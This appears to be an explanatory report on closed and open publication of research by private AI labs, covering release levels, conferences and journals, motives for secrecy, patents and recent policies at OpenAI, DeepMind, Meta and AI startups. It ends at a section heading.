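# Closed and Open Publication of Research by Private AI Labs, and the Pace of Progress

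## Forms of research release and what each lets outsiders do

Private AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, that research artificial intelligence and sell products built on it. University scientists make their careers by publishing their findings, but a company can choose to publish a finding, release only part of it, or keep it secret. If one of its teams develops a better training method, or a program that beats the best human players at a game, the company can announce the result in a blog post, describe it in a scientific article, release the code, or let anyone download the trained system. Each choice lets outsiders do different things, so it is hard to assess a claim that openness speeds up or slows down AI without knowing what the lab released and whose progress the claim is about.

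### Levels of release

The lowest level is an announcement, such as a blog post, a press release, or a video of the system at work. Outsiders can cite it but do little else with it. Sometimes the company also sells access through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to a model running on the company's computers. Customers can use the model and probe its behavior without learning how the company made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of this kind of release and Google's Flamingo as an example of a fully closed model. Outsiders could not query Flamingo, although its makers had described how it worked in a long paper.

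A paper explains an idea and reports the experiments. Readers can judge the reasoning, compare the reported scores with their own, and try to reproduce the work. Whether they succeed depends on how much detail the lab included. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) finds that the technical papers firms issue with new models, and the shorter "model cards" that often accompany them, are typically not enough to replicate the model.

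Some papers include pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in a notation halfway between English and a programming language. It shows what the algorithm does and in what order, but usually leaves out the settings, such as the size of each training step, and the engineering needed to run the program on thousands of chips. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, treat each missing item as a separate barrier. Without pseudocode or code, the algorithm stays ambiguous. If the data or the details of the training and test split are missing, an outside team spends time and computing power finding something comparable. If the settings are missing, the team has to search for good ones. When two methods score almost the same, a difference in hardware or software versions can change which one scores higher.

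Code removes much of this guesswork, because outsiders can run the method instead of interpreting a description of it. How much it helps is uncertain. Coakley and colleagues rely on figures from an earlier study that reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), but only five of 15 that shared data alone (33%). The gap is large, but it rests on only 22 papers, and researchers who share their code may also have sounder results. In a larger test, Edward Raff reproduced 63.4% of 255 papers by rewriting their algorithms from scratch, so outsiders can often reproduce a paper without its code, though with more work. Shared code doesn't always run, either. Collberg and Proebsting tested 601 computer science papers that shared code and could get it to run for only 48.3% of them.

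The next kind of release is data, which take an unusual form in reinforcement learning (RL), where a system learns by trial and reward instead of copying examples. The system follows a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. It acts in an *environment*, which can be a board game, a simulated robot, or a set of mathematics problems with a program that checks the answers. After an action, the environment returns a new situation and a *reward*, a number measuring how well the system did. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. In the standard formulation, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards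 count for less. When the system is a language model, the model is the policy, and each fragment of text it writes is an action.

An RL system generates most of its own training data by acting. An outside group cannot just download those data and retrain, because a slightly different policy would have met different situations. It needs the environment and the exact rule for assigning rewards. If a lab releases its RL code but keeps the environment private, outsiders can study the method but lack the main thing they need to rerun the training.

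Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, examine its internals and adapt it to a new purpose with some further training, which costs far less than starting over. They can't repeat the original training or see what went into it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-OSS in this class. Meta's Llama models belong there too. Meta supplies code for running them but not for training them, and its license restricts their use, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people typically do not count them as open source.

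The most open form of release is the full training record. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) requires every dataset used in training and testing, the code for preparing the data and for training, running and benchmarking the model, and the documentation. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also lists intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. With all this, an outsider can retrain the model, change one step and see what difference it makes, or trace when during training an ability first appeared. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project, came close to this level of openness, with weights, data and code all available under some restrictions on use. Developers disagree about how much must be released for a model to count as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition for ordinary software,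 accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself, but critics contest that.

These levels are only roughly ordered. A lab can release weights while withholding the training code and data, as OpenAI and Meta did, or release code and keep the weights. Which is more useful depends on the recipient. A university group with a few graphics cards can do a lot with downloaded weights and very little with training code that needs a data center. A rival company with its own data center may well find the code more useful.

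### Two meanings of "closed"

People use "closed" in two senses when they talk about journals. It can mean that readers or their libraries must pay to read the text, or that authors withhold their code, data or weights.

Whether a paper is free to read does not determine whether its code and other materials are released. The big AI conferences put their papers online for free, but Coakley and colleagues found that 31% of the experimental papers at five of them in 2024 offered no code. *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code, and DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1 in 2025, when the model's weights were already openly available to download. Subscription journals can carry complete materials, and some encourage it.

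A paywall is also a smaller obstacle than withheld code. Readers have to pay a fee or search for the free preprint that usually exists, which is a real burden for people at poorer universities, but rebuilding withheld code can take months.

### Conferences, preprints and journals

Researchers in most sciences publish in journals, but computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where committees of researchers review full papers against a fixed deadline. Lance Fortnow, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2009, traced this practice to the field's youth. Computer science grew quickly after the 1950s, just as jet travel made meetings easy, and it had no established journal tradition. The main argument for conferences was speed. In a 1999 memo that Fortnow quotes, the Computing Research Association estimated the time to print at seven months for a conference and one to two years for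 a journal, and claimed that conference papers got more reviews. Fortnow thought the argument no longer held. The web had made time to print less relevant, and he preferred two or three careful journal reviews to four or five rushed conference reviews.

Machine learning conferences have kept growing. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In 2026, authors waited 141 days for a decision, from 6 May to 24 September, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*. At the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the median time from submission to acceptance was 255 days, according to Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile*. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the journal's covers just 36 articles and includes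 the time authors spent on revisions.

Even 141 days is slow for this field, so researchers post preprints, mostly on arXiv, a free online archive that screens submissions lightly and usually posts them within days. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people about posting preprints, nearly all of them academics in AI or human-computer interaction. Nine called it a community norm. Interviewees also wanted their work to be seen among so many papers, and they feared that someone else would publish the idea first, a risk that a date-stamped preprint reduces. By contrast, one interviewee's former advisor in biotechnology had forbidden posting a master's thesis. NeurIPS (2026) explicitly allows preprints in its handbook for authors, although they can reveal the authors' names to reviewers who are not supposed to know them.

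arXiv has lately grown stricter, because of a surge of machine-written submissions. It now takes computer science surveys and position papers only after peer review, though The Decoder notes that ordinary research papers are exempt, and authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. A lab with a new method can still put it in front of the whole field within a week.

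Halpern and Parkes (2011), in *Viewpoint*, named two functions of journals, certification (a signal that the work has passed competent review) and publicity. In computer science, a leading conference already certifies a paper to colleagues. A journal like *Science* or *Nature* can still add publicity, because it reaches people who have never heard of NeurIPS, including policy makers and their science advisers. Journals and conferences have also begun to share papers. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 papers from machine learning and statistics journals that their authors will present at the conference.

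None of these venues guarantees access to a paper's materials. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require it. Even so, the proportion of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024 across the five conferences. Researchers disagree about the cause. In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023) found that code sharing at NeurIPS rose by about 20 percentage points in 2019, the year the conference introduced a reproducibility checklist, and attributed the increase to the checklist. Coakley and colleagues studied more conferences over more years and found that the upward trend began before the checklists and did not generally accelerate after them. Their evidence is broader, and it suggests that researchers' own habits caused most of the rise.

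### The 2018 pledge against *Nature Machine Intelligence*

Machine learning researchers had opposed paywalls before. In 2001 much of the editorial board of the subscription journal *Machine Learning* resigned and backed a free one, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. On 28 April 2018, after the publisher Springer Nature announced a new subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a group coordinated by Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University posted a pledge not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. The pledge had 2,160 signatures by the morning of 1 May, according to *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (Retraction Watch, 2018), and about 3,000 by 15 May, according to *Boycott highlights AI's publishing rebellion* (Hutson, *Science*, 2018).

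The signers argued that the field already had good outlets that charged neither readers nor authors, so a closed journal of record would be "a retrograde step". Dietterich added that free access speeds up science because anyone anywhere can read the latest work and contribute. He told Gizmodo that the field had no tradition of publishing in *Nature*, so signers gave nothing up, and he accused the publisher of using its name in the natural sciences to make money from a fashionable subject. The journal replied that it could coexist with free outlets and would connect different disciplines. A spokesperson said that selective editing costs money and that it was fairer to spread the cost over many readers than to charge a few authors.

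Dietterich hoped that the publisher would either make the journal free or decide that there was no business in it. Instead, *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched with subscriptions in January 2019. *Nature journal list*, a university library's record of publishing models, now lists it as "hybrid", which means that authors can pay to make their own articles free to read. This does not meet the signers' terms, because the pledge also rejected author fees. For 2021, the journal had the highest impact factor, a citation average, of the 144 journals in its AI category.

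The pledge concerned only the first kind of closure and did not cover code, data or weights. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report found this odd, given how many academics were leaving for companies that could keep their work from the public altogether. The new journal was fairly open in the second sense. *Launch of Nature Machine Intelligence* (Petrowicz, 2019) describes a trial in which authors attached code that reviewers and readers could run. The chief editor called uptake "very high", but the account comes from the publisher's marketing staff and gives no figures.

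### Three senses of "pace of progress"

Dietterich's claim that open access speeds up science sounds simple, but "pace" can mean at least three things here.

The pace of progress can mean how many results the whole field produces. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, though one of the five did not meet in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the growth. Sharing became normal over the same decade, but AI also gained a great deal of money and many researchers, so we can't infer much from these figures about what sharing contributed.

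Pace can also mean how long a method takes to spread, from the day a lab first reveals it to the day outsiders routinely use it, or how fast the leading labs improve the most capable systems. Someone worried about the risks of advanced AI will usually care most about the leading labs' speed, while a graduate student choosing a thesis topic will usually care most about how soon a method becomes usable.

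A single release policy can push different measures of progress in opposite directions. If a lab publishes a paper but withholds the code, the method spreads more slowly because each group has to rebuild it, but the number of papers may rise because each successful rebuild can be published. The lab also keeps a head start over its rivals. Whether the frontier then moves faster or slower depends on what the lab does with that lead and what its rivals would have done with the code. If the lab releases everything, the method may spread in weeks, but the lab's engineers lose time preparing the release and a competitor catches up without doing the original work.

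## Why labs publish, delay or withhold

A company that publishes a new method can't take it back, and its competitors can read it for almost nothing. Economists call the resulting loss a proprietary cost. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia modeled how this cost can lead managers to withhold information even when investors would reward them for disclosing it. The cost should be especially high for research papers, because they are detailed and others can use them. Yet companies kept publishing them, presumably because they expected something in return. *Publishing to Coordinate* (Jiao, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) reports that the number of AI papers with at least one author at a listed US company rose from 2,592 in 2014 to 6,609 in 2019, at a time when large companies had been retreating from scientific research for decades.

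### Hiring

Hiring is the motive for publishing with the most evidence. People with doctorates in machine learning come from a system that hires researchers based on their papers, so an employer that forbids publishing makes it harder for them to change jobs later. Such an employer has to pay more or accept weaker candidates.

In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI (2024) quoted this passage in its public answer to Musk's lawsuit. In the full email, reproduced on the website Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

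*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) estimates how much having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raises a researcher's chance of working at a big technology firm. The study uses data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which releases all its submissions and referee scores, including those of rejected papers. For borderline papers, acceptance depends partly on luck. The economists started with about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 and excluded those who already worked at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. They then compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors whose scores, education and job history resembled those of the accepted group. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six firms by 2.9 percentage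 points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. For students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points in the third year.

These are large effects for a single paper, and they explain why researchers care whether an employer lets them publish. They don't show that a company attracts more applicants by publishing more. The economist Nur Ahmed comes closer to that question in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, which uses data from 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million company papers. When companies tried to recruit more AI staff, they published more AI papers, mainly in the fields they were hiring for. *The Big Reveal*, a 2022 summary of the same research, adds that the link was strongest when companies wanted highly skilled people, such as those with PhDs. That fits Ahmed's explanation that scarce scientists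 can bargain for the right to publish.

A company with a big AI project will both hire and publish, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the need to hire leads companies to publish. Ahmed addresses this by using differences in how exposed each company was to AI, assuming that exposure changes a company's need for staff without directly changing its output of papers. This is debatable, since an exposed company may also have more AI research to write up. Ahmed also used machine learning to estimate the papers' commercial value and found that companies tended to publish the less valuable work, which would let them meet their scientists' demand for publications while giving up little of commercial value.

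### Credit, customers and suppliers

A dated paper establishes who had an idea first. It also adds the idea to the "prior art", the public knowledge patent examiners use to judge whether an invention is new, so a rival can't patent the same idea later and charge the inventor for using it. Lawyers call this defensive publishing. A sufficiently detailed blog post has the same effects, so a company with this motive has no particular reason to choose a journal or conference.

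Papers may also impress investors, who can't easily judge a research team from outside. Jiao and colleagues found that companies with more AI papers relative to their assets had higher stock returns the following year. The delay makes this weaker evidence that companies publish to impress investors. If investors had understood the papers when they came out, the share price would have risen then, and the later returns would have been ordinary. Any benefit to the share price may therefore come long after publication.

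Giving away software or model weights can win customers. Developers who build on a company's free model may later pay the company to host it, and the company can learn from what they do with it. In the economic model in *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), the owner of an AI model first chooses how open to make it, and developers then choose which AI model to build on. Openness costs the owner some sales now but improves its next AI model, which attracts more developers. Using data from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate cost.

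They attribute the rest to future value from later adoption and learning, which they don't observe directly. Instead, they assume companies choose the most profitable level of openness and infer how large the future benefits must be to justify it. If Meta or DeepSeek opened a model to attract staff, to hurt a competitor or by mistake, their method would count that as future value too. The economist Habibi, whose work they summarize, finds that the incentive to open a model may weaken as its quality approaches the frontier.

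Jiao and colleagues propose a less familiar motive for publishing, coordination with suppliers. A parts maker might hesitate to hire AI specialists if its main customer could drop AI next year. Publishing research suggests that the customer is committed to AI, and shows all its suppliers at once what to prepare for. The researchers used data from 2014 to 2019 covering 43,137 firm-years, where a firm-year is one company observed for one year. They compared each company with itself over time to test whether its suppliers employed more AI staff the year after it published more AI papers. An increase of one standard deviation in papers was associated with 7.1% more AI staff at suppliers. The link was stronger for newer supply relationships, which is consistent with the theory, and there was no significant link for customers, business partners or competitors.

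The competitor result suggests that these papers did little to help rivals catch up. But only about 2% of the firm-years had any AI paper, so the result rests on a small group of companies, and there was no natural experiment to separate cause from coincidence. The study also emphasizes that papers predicted supplier hiring while patents did not. The estimates were 0.146 for papers and 0.091 for patents, and only the first was statistically significant, which is not good evidence that they differ. For AI labs, the important suppliers are chipmakers and cloud companies. Nvidia eventually designed hardware around the transformer, a method Google had published, but one example can't show that Google published it to encourage such hardware.

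### Patents and the transformer

In many industries, a company can publish an invention and keep control of it by applying for a patent first. AI methods fit this system badly. A good example is the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Google researchers described it in June 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*.

Earlier language systems typically processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, through an operation called attention:

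attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. These lists form the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the length of a key. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K scores how well each query matches each key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output for each word is the weighted average of the values. Chips can do these multiplications in parallel, which made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

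A skilled engineer can rebuild the transformer from the paper that introduced it. Google applied for a patent, which the US patent office granted in October 2019, but OpenAI had already released its first GPT model, also a transformer, in 2018. The patent came too late to keep a competitor from learning the method, and anyone who read the application would have learned it there too.

Patents have other weaknesses besides timing. US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas or mathematical formulas as such, so an applicant has to claim a more specific system that uses them, and a competitor can change the system. For example, the 2017 Transformer had one half that read the source sentence and another that wrote the translation, and GPT kept only the writing half. Infringement is also hard to detect, because a company trains its models inside its own data centers and customers see only the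 outputs.

Companies still patent AI heavily. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that industry's share of US AI patents rose from 86% to 95% over roughly two decades. A large portfolio can help a company negotiate or threaten a competitor that sues first, even if no single patent stops others from using a method.

When patents are weak, the company that profits from an idea is often the one with the chips, data and customers to exploit it. Akcigit and colleagues think the transformer favored large companies for this reason. The yearly rate at which academic AI researchers under 40 left for big, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the rate for other firms stayed flat. This timing is consistent with their explanation but doesn't test it. They count a firm as established only once it is 20 years old, so some of the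 increase may come from Google, founded in 1998, entering that category in 2018.

### Rivals and misuse

Secrecy is the main alternative to a patent, and labs give commercial and safety reasons for it that are hard to separate. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, one company said it withheld specific numbers because they could expose trade secrets and, through reverse engineering, security vulnerabilities. Sutskever made a stronger safety argument in his 2016 email, warning that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI acted on a milder version of this worry in February 2019, when it described its GPT-2 model but withheld the largest version until November for fear of machine-written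 disinformation.

What a lab withholds gives some indication of its reasons. Weights and detailed training recipes could help both competitors and criminals. The energy used in a training run is of little use to a criminal, but competitors can infer something about the run's scale from it. According to the index, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. Fear of misuse does not convincingly explain that change.

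*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a disclosure ladder that would separate evidence about a system from the means to build it. The ladder is modeled on the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and adverse events but keep the synthesis route private. One level is a timed release, in which the lab announces a result and its rationale now and hands over the materials later. This should be acceptable to a lab that worries only about misuse, but a lab that also wants to hide its progress may object, because competitors can learn something from the announcement alone.

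*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes that last problem. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model could find serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and restricted access to it. The warning helped defenders, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had built such a model. In Ding's model, a lab with evidence of a danger gains b if it publishes a warning, because others will take precautions. Preparing the warning reduces this gain by k, which varies evenly between 0 and C from lab to lab. If a rival responds by speeding up its research, which happens with probability x, the lab loses K. K is greater for an advanced lab, which has more of a lead to lose. A lab therefore warns when k is at most b − Kx, and the proportion of labs that warn is (b − Kx)/C.

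As an invented example, let b be 4, C be 10, and K be 4 for advanced labs and 2 for the others. Suppose that 60% of the labs with evidence of danger are advanced, and that the rival finds it worth speeding up only if at least half the warnings come from advanced labs. In equilibrium, 20% of the advanced labs and 30% of the others warn, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a government rewards warnings and b rises to 5, 25% of the advanced labs and 37.5% of the others warn, but the rival speeds up after 62.5% of warnings. Half the warnings still come from advanced labs, so an observer who looked only at the share of warnings from each kind of lab would not see that the rival was speeding up more often.

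This result is theoretical, and it holds only if the rival believes it can still catch up. If the lead looked insurmountable, the same news would discourage the rival. Ding does cite one sign that labs react to such news. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumors of an outside breakthrough. In the model, if preventing a shared accident is a lab's only reward for warning, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident even though they sometimes provoke a rival.

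### When to publish: an illustration

Whether a lab publishes a method now, later or never depends heavily on how soon someone else will find it. The numbers in this illustration are invented. A lab's lead is worth 10 a month until the lab publishes or a rival finds the method in month m. Publishing before the rival finds it is worth 40 in credit, hiring and the other benefits, less 2 for each month of delay. Publishing after that is worth nothing.

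| Rival finds the method in | Publish now | Publish after six months | Never publish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Month 3 | **40** | 30 | 30 |
| Month 7 | 40 | **88** | 70 |
| Month 12 | 40 | 88 | **120** |

If the rival needs seven months, a lab that waits six months to publish collects 60 from its lead and 28 from publishing, or 88 in total. If the rival needs only three, the lab collects 30 and loses the credit. Each policy is best in one of the three cases.

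The lab doesn't know m when it decides. If the three dates are equally likely, never publishing is worth 73 on average, waiting six months 69, and publishing at once 40. If month 7 is twice as likely as either of the others, waiting six months is the best choice, worth 73.5 on average against 72.5 for never publishing. Google DeepMind reportedly applies a six-month embargo to some of its papers.

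The value of the lead matters just as much. If it falls from 10 a month to 2, publishing at once is at least as good as the alternatives in all three cases. Google may have been in roughly this position in 2017, when hardly anyone was paying for large language models and the company had a lot to gain from its reputation among researchers. Once such models earn billions, the same calculation favors not publishing, even if managers value openness as much as before.

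### What researchers publish after they join a company

Two studies, using different samples and comparisons, find that researchers publish much less after moving to companies, as expected if companies withhold more than universities do.

In a sample separate from the ICLR authors, Miserocchi and colleagues compared computer scientists who moved to one of the six big firms with others who moved into tenure-track university jobs. Five years after the move, those at the firms published about 46% fewer AI papers and 57% fewer computer science papers overall than the university group. The economists estimate that these moves to firms keep about 1,050 AI papers a year out of the public record. They are cautious about that number because the people who joined the firms had been publishing at a fast-rising rate beforehand. Some decline would have followed anyway if they had been working unusually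 hard to get hired, but the true loss is larger than the estimate if they would otherwise have kept up the pace.

Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US census data on 42,000 AI researchers. They compared people who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved from one university to another. Three years after the move, those who had joined industry published 65% fewer papers and obtained 530% more patents, though from a low base. The two groups had followed similar paths before moving, which somewhat strengthens the case that joining industry caused the differences. Those who joined industry also saw their earnings rise by 63% relative to the university movers, part of which may compensate them for giving up a public research career.

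The 65% is more comparable to Miserocchi and colleagues' 57% than to their 46%, because the 65% and the 57% both cover more than AI papers. But neither study directly measures today's leading labs. The census study counts any employer outside higher education as "industry", including hospitals and small consultancies, and the six firms in the other study don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

Neither study can count research that a company kept secret. A researcher who works on products may also have no paper to withhold. The rise in patents suggests that many of these people kept inventing, and Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that firms replaced much of the public work with internal research. They also found that people at the big firms became more likely to produce highly cited AI papers, even as their total output fell. This looks more like selective publishing than a general ban, although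 access to more computing power could also have made the remaining papers more influential.

### Why choose a prestigious journal?

A company can publish a paper but keep the code private. In the illustration, suppose a rival needs four months to rebuild the method from the paper, and the lab gets the same credit as before. Publishing at once without the code is then worth 70, 80 or 80, depending on when the rival would have found the method alone. The average is 77, higher than for any of the three original policies. Waiting six months and then publishing without the code raises the average to 85.

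A journal such as *Nature* seems well suited to this strategy, because it certifies a result and publicizes it well beyond the field. Its slow review is a minor drawback if the lab wants a delay anyway. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and the company announced the win the following January, together with a paper in *Nature*.

The evidence supports only part of this. A company that wants recognition from AI researchers doesn't need a journal. The ICLR results show that a conference paper is enough to change a career, and conferences don't require code. Ahmed's findings suggest that a company could also publish its less valuable projects and keep the rest secret. It could then earn recognition while releasing the materials for every paper it publishes.

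Companies that publish in prestigious journals aren't always secretive, as DeepSeek's R1 paper in *Nature* shows. Jiao and colleagues' stock market result doesn't separate journals from conferences, so it can't show whether investors care which one a company chooses. The case for a journal is most plausible when the company needs to convince people outside machine learning. The biologists and drug companies that might use AlphaFold 3, for example, are much more likely to read *Nature* than the proceedings of an AI conference.

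## How much private labs now publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published freely in the late 2010s, and all three have since become more restrictive. OpenAI stopped explaining how it builds its best models. DeepMind began to delay or drop some papers, and Meta added a review step for its research lab and reversed its policy on model weights twice. No single figure measures all these changes, and most available figures leave out the papers that labs held back.

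### OpenAI

When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Encouraging researchers to publish is a weak commitment, and Sutskever's email shows that within weeks at least one founder expected OpenAI to become less open. Still, for several years OpenAI released reinforcement learning software and environments along with its papers.

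OpenAI then became less open in stages. In 2019, it delayed the release of the largest version of GPT-2. In 2020, it published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its architecture and the mixture of its training text, but it kept the weights private and sold access through an API. With GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, training method and details of how it had built the dataset, citing both competition and safety. The GPT-4 technical report did include exam and benchmark scores, and it showed that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs.

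In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but did not release the training data or code.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The report, extracted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), drew on seven current and former research scientists. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

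The embargo only delays a paper, though six months is a long time in a field where a lab can post a preprint within a week. A paper that fails the vetting may never appear, and nobody outside the lab would know it existed.

Vetting can also distort the public record. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers with ideas that competitors could exploit and papers that made Google's Gemini models look bad next to others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the same report, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The risk of helping competitors explains the reluctance to share the first kind of paper well, but the others less well, because an unflattering comparison gives competitors no new method. If a company publishes only the comparisons that suit it, readers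 will get a biased picture of its models even when every published number is correct.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). That reply is compatible with the embargo, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers a year and still withhold the few that its competitors most want to read.

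### Meta

Meta's research lab, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), had a strong tradition of openness. AI pioneer Yann LeCun co-founded it in 2013, and its researchers developed PyTorch, the free software in which much of the field writes its models. In autumn 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had begun requiring additional review before FAIR could publish. Two people confirmed the change, and six said some members saw it as a new limit on their freedom. LeCun was so bothered that he mused to colleagues about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist.

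A Meta spokesperson quoted in heise online's *FAIR* said that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. Both accounts could be true, because an extra review can discourage or slow publication even if the reviewers never reject a paper.

Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, mostly at FAIR, while continuing to hire for a newer group called TBD Lab, according to EMARKETER's *Meta slashes AI research team to fast-track product rollouts*. A smaller lab will write fewer papers whatever its publication rules, so if FAIR's output falls in the next few years, the number of papers alone won't show how much of the drop comes from the review and how much from the layoffs.

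Meta's Llama models had made it the best-known American company offering large language models for download. On 8 April 2026, however, it released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganized AI division, and kept the design and code private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy.

The closed period was short. On 10 August Meta released a small open model, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower US barriers to open-source AI so that American companies could compete better with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1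 model and an account of how it trained them.

On 15 October Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on a high-end Apple desktop computer. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training before releasing it and said it met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework.

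By late 2026 Meta was again giving away the weights of a large model, about six months after the first Muse Spark, which was closed. Its rules for papers may have stayed as strict as before, because Meta could release weights and still restrict papers. Weights let outsiders use what Meta has built, while FAIR's papers explain ideas that others could use to build something different.

### Startups that publish nothing

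These three labs are unusually prominent. *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in July 2026, covers a broader group of AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. John Ioannidis of Stanford University, who studies how science works, wrote it with colleagues. In 2015 he was the first to publicly question why the blood-testing startup Theranos had so little peer-reviewed research. Theranos turned out to be a fraud, and he wanted to know whether AI startups showed a similar pattern.

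*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, summarizes a study of all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. The researchers searched for the companies' journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints. They counted only those with a first or corresponding author from the company, which usually means that the company did a substantial part of the work. They found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. In 2025 the unicorns accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers.

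The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more papers that met the criteria.

Ioannidis finds it paradoxical that companies said to be reshaping science appear so little in the scientific literature, because outsiders then can't judge whether their claims are true and reproducible. That is a fair complaint about companies that make scientific claims, but many unicorns sell software built on other people's models and may have done no research worth publishing. The study can't distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that hides its results.

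The main objection to the study by Ioannidis and colleagues is that it didn't track blog posts, technical reports, or the code and data released with them. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face points out that AI companies often announce their work this way because peer review can take months or years. He thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the result and build on it.

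Ghosh is right that the study undercounts what startups share. That objection applies well to a startup that posts a model with its weights and a detailed report, but not to a company whose blog post contains only benchmark scores. GPT-4's technical report was freely available online and nearly 100 pages long, yet it left out the details Ghosh cares about. A better study would count the materials in each release, whatever its format.

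The study has two other limitations as evidence about leading labs. First, it covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google DeepMind and Meta. Second, citations accumulate over time, and the study goes back to 1998. Much of OpenAI's 40% share probably comes from papers published in its more open years, and the share would stay high for some time even if the company stopped publishing.

### The papers that do appear

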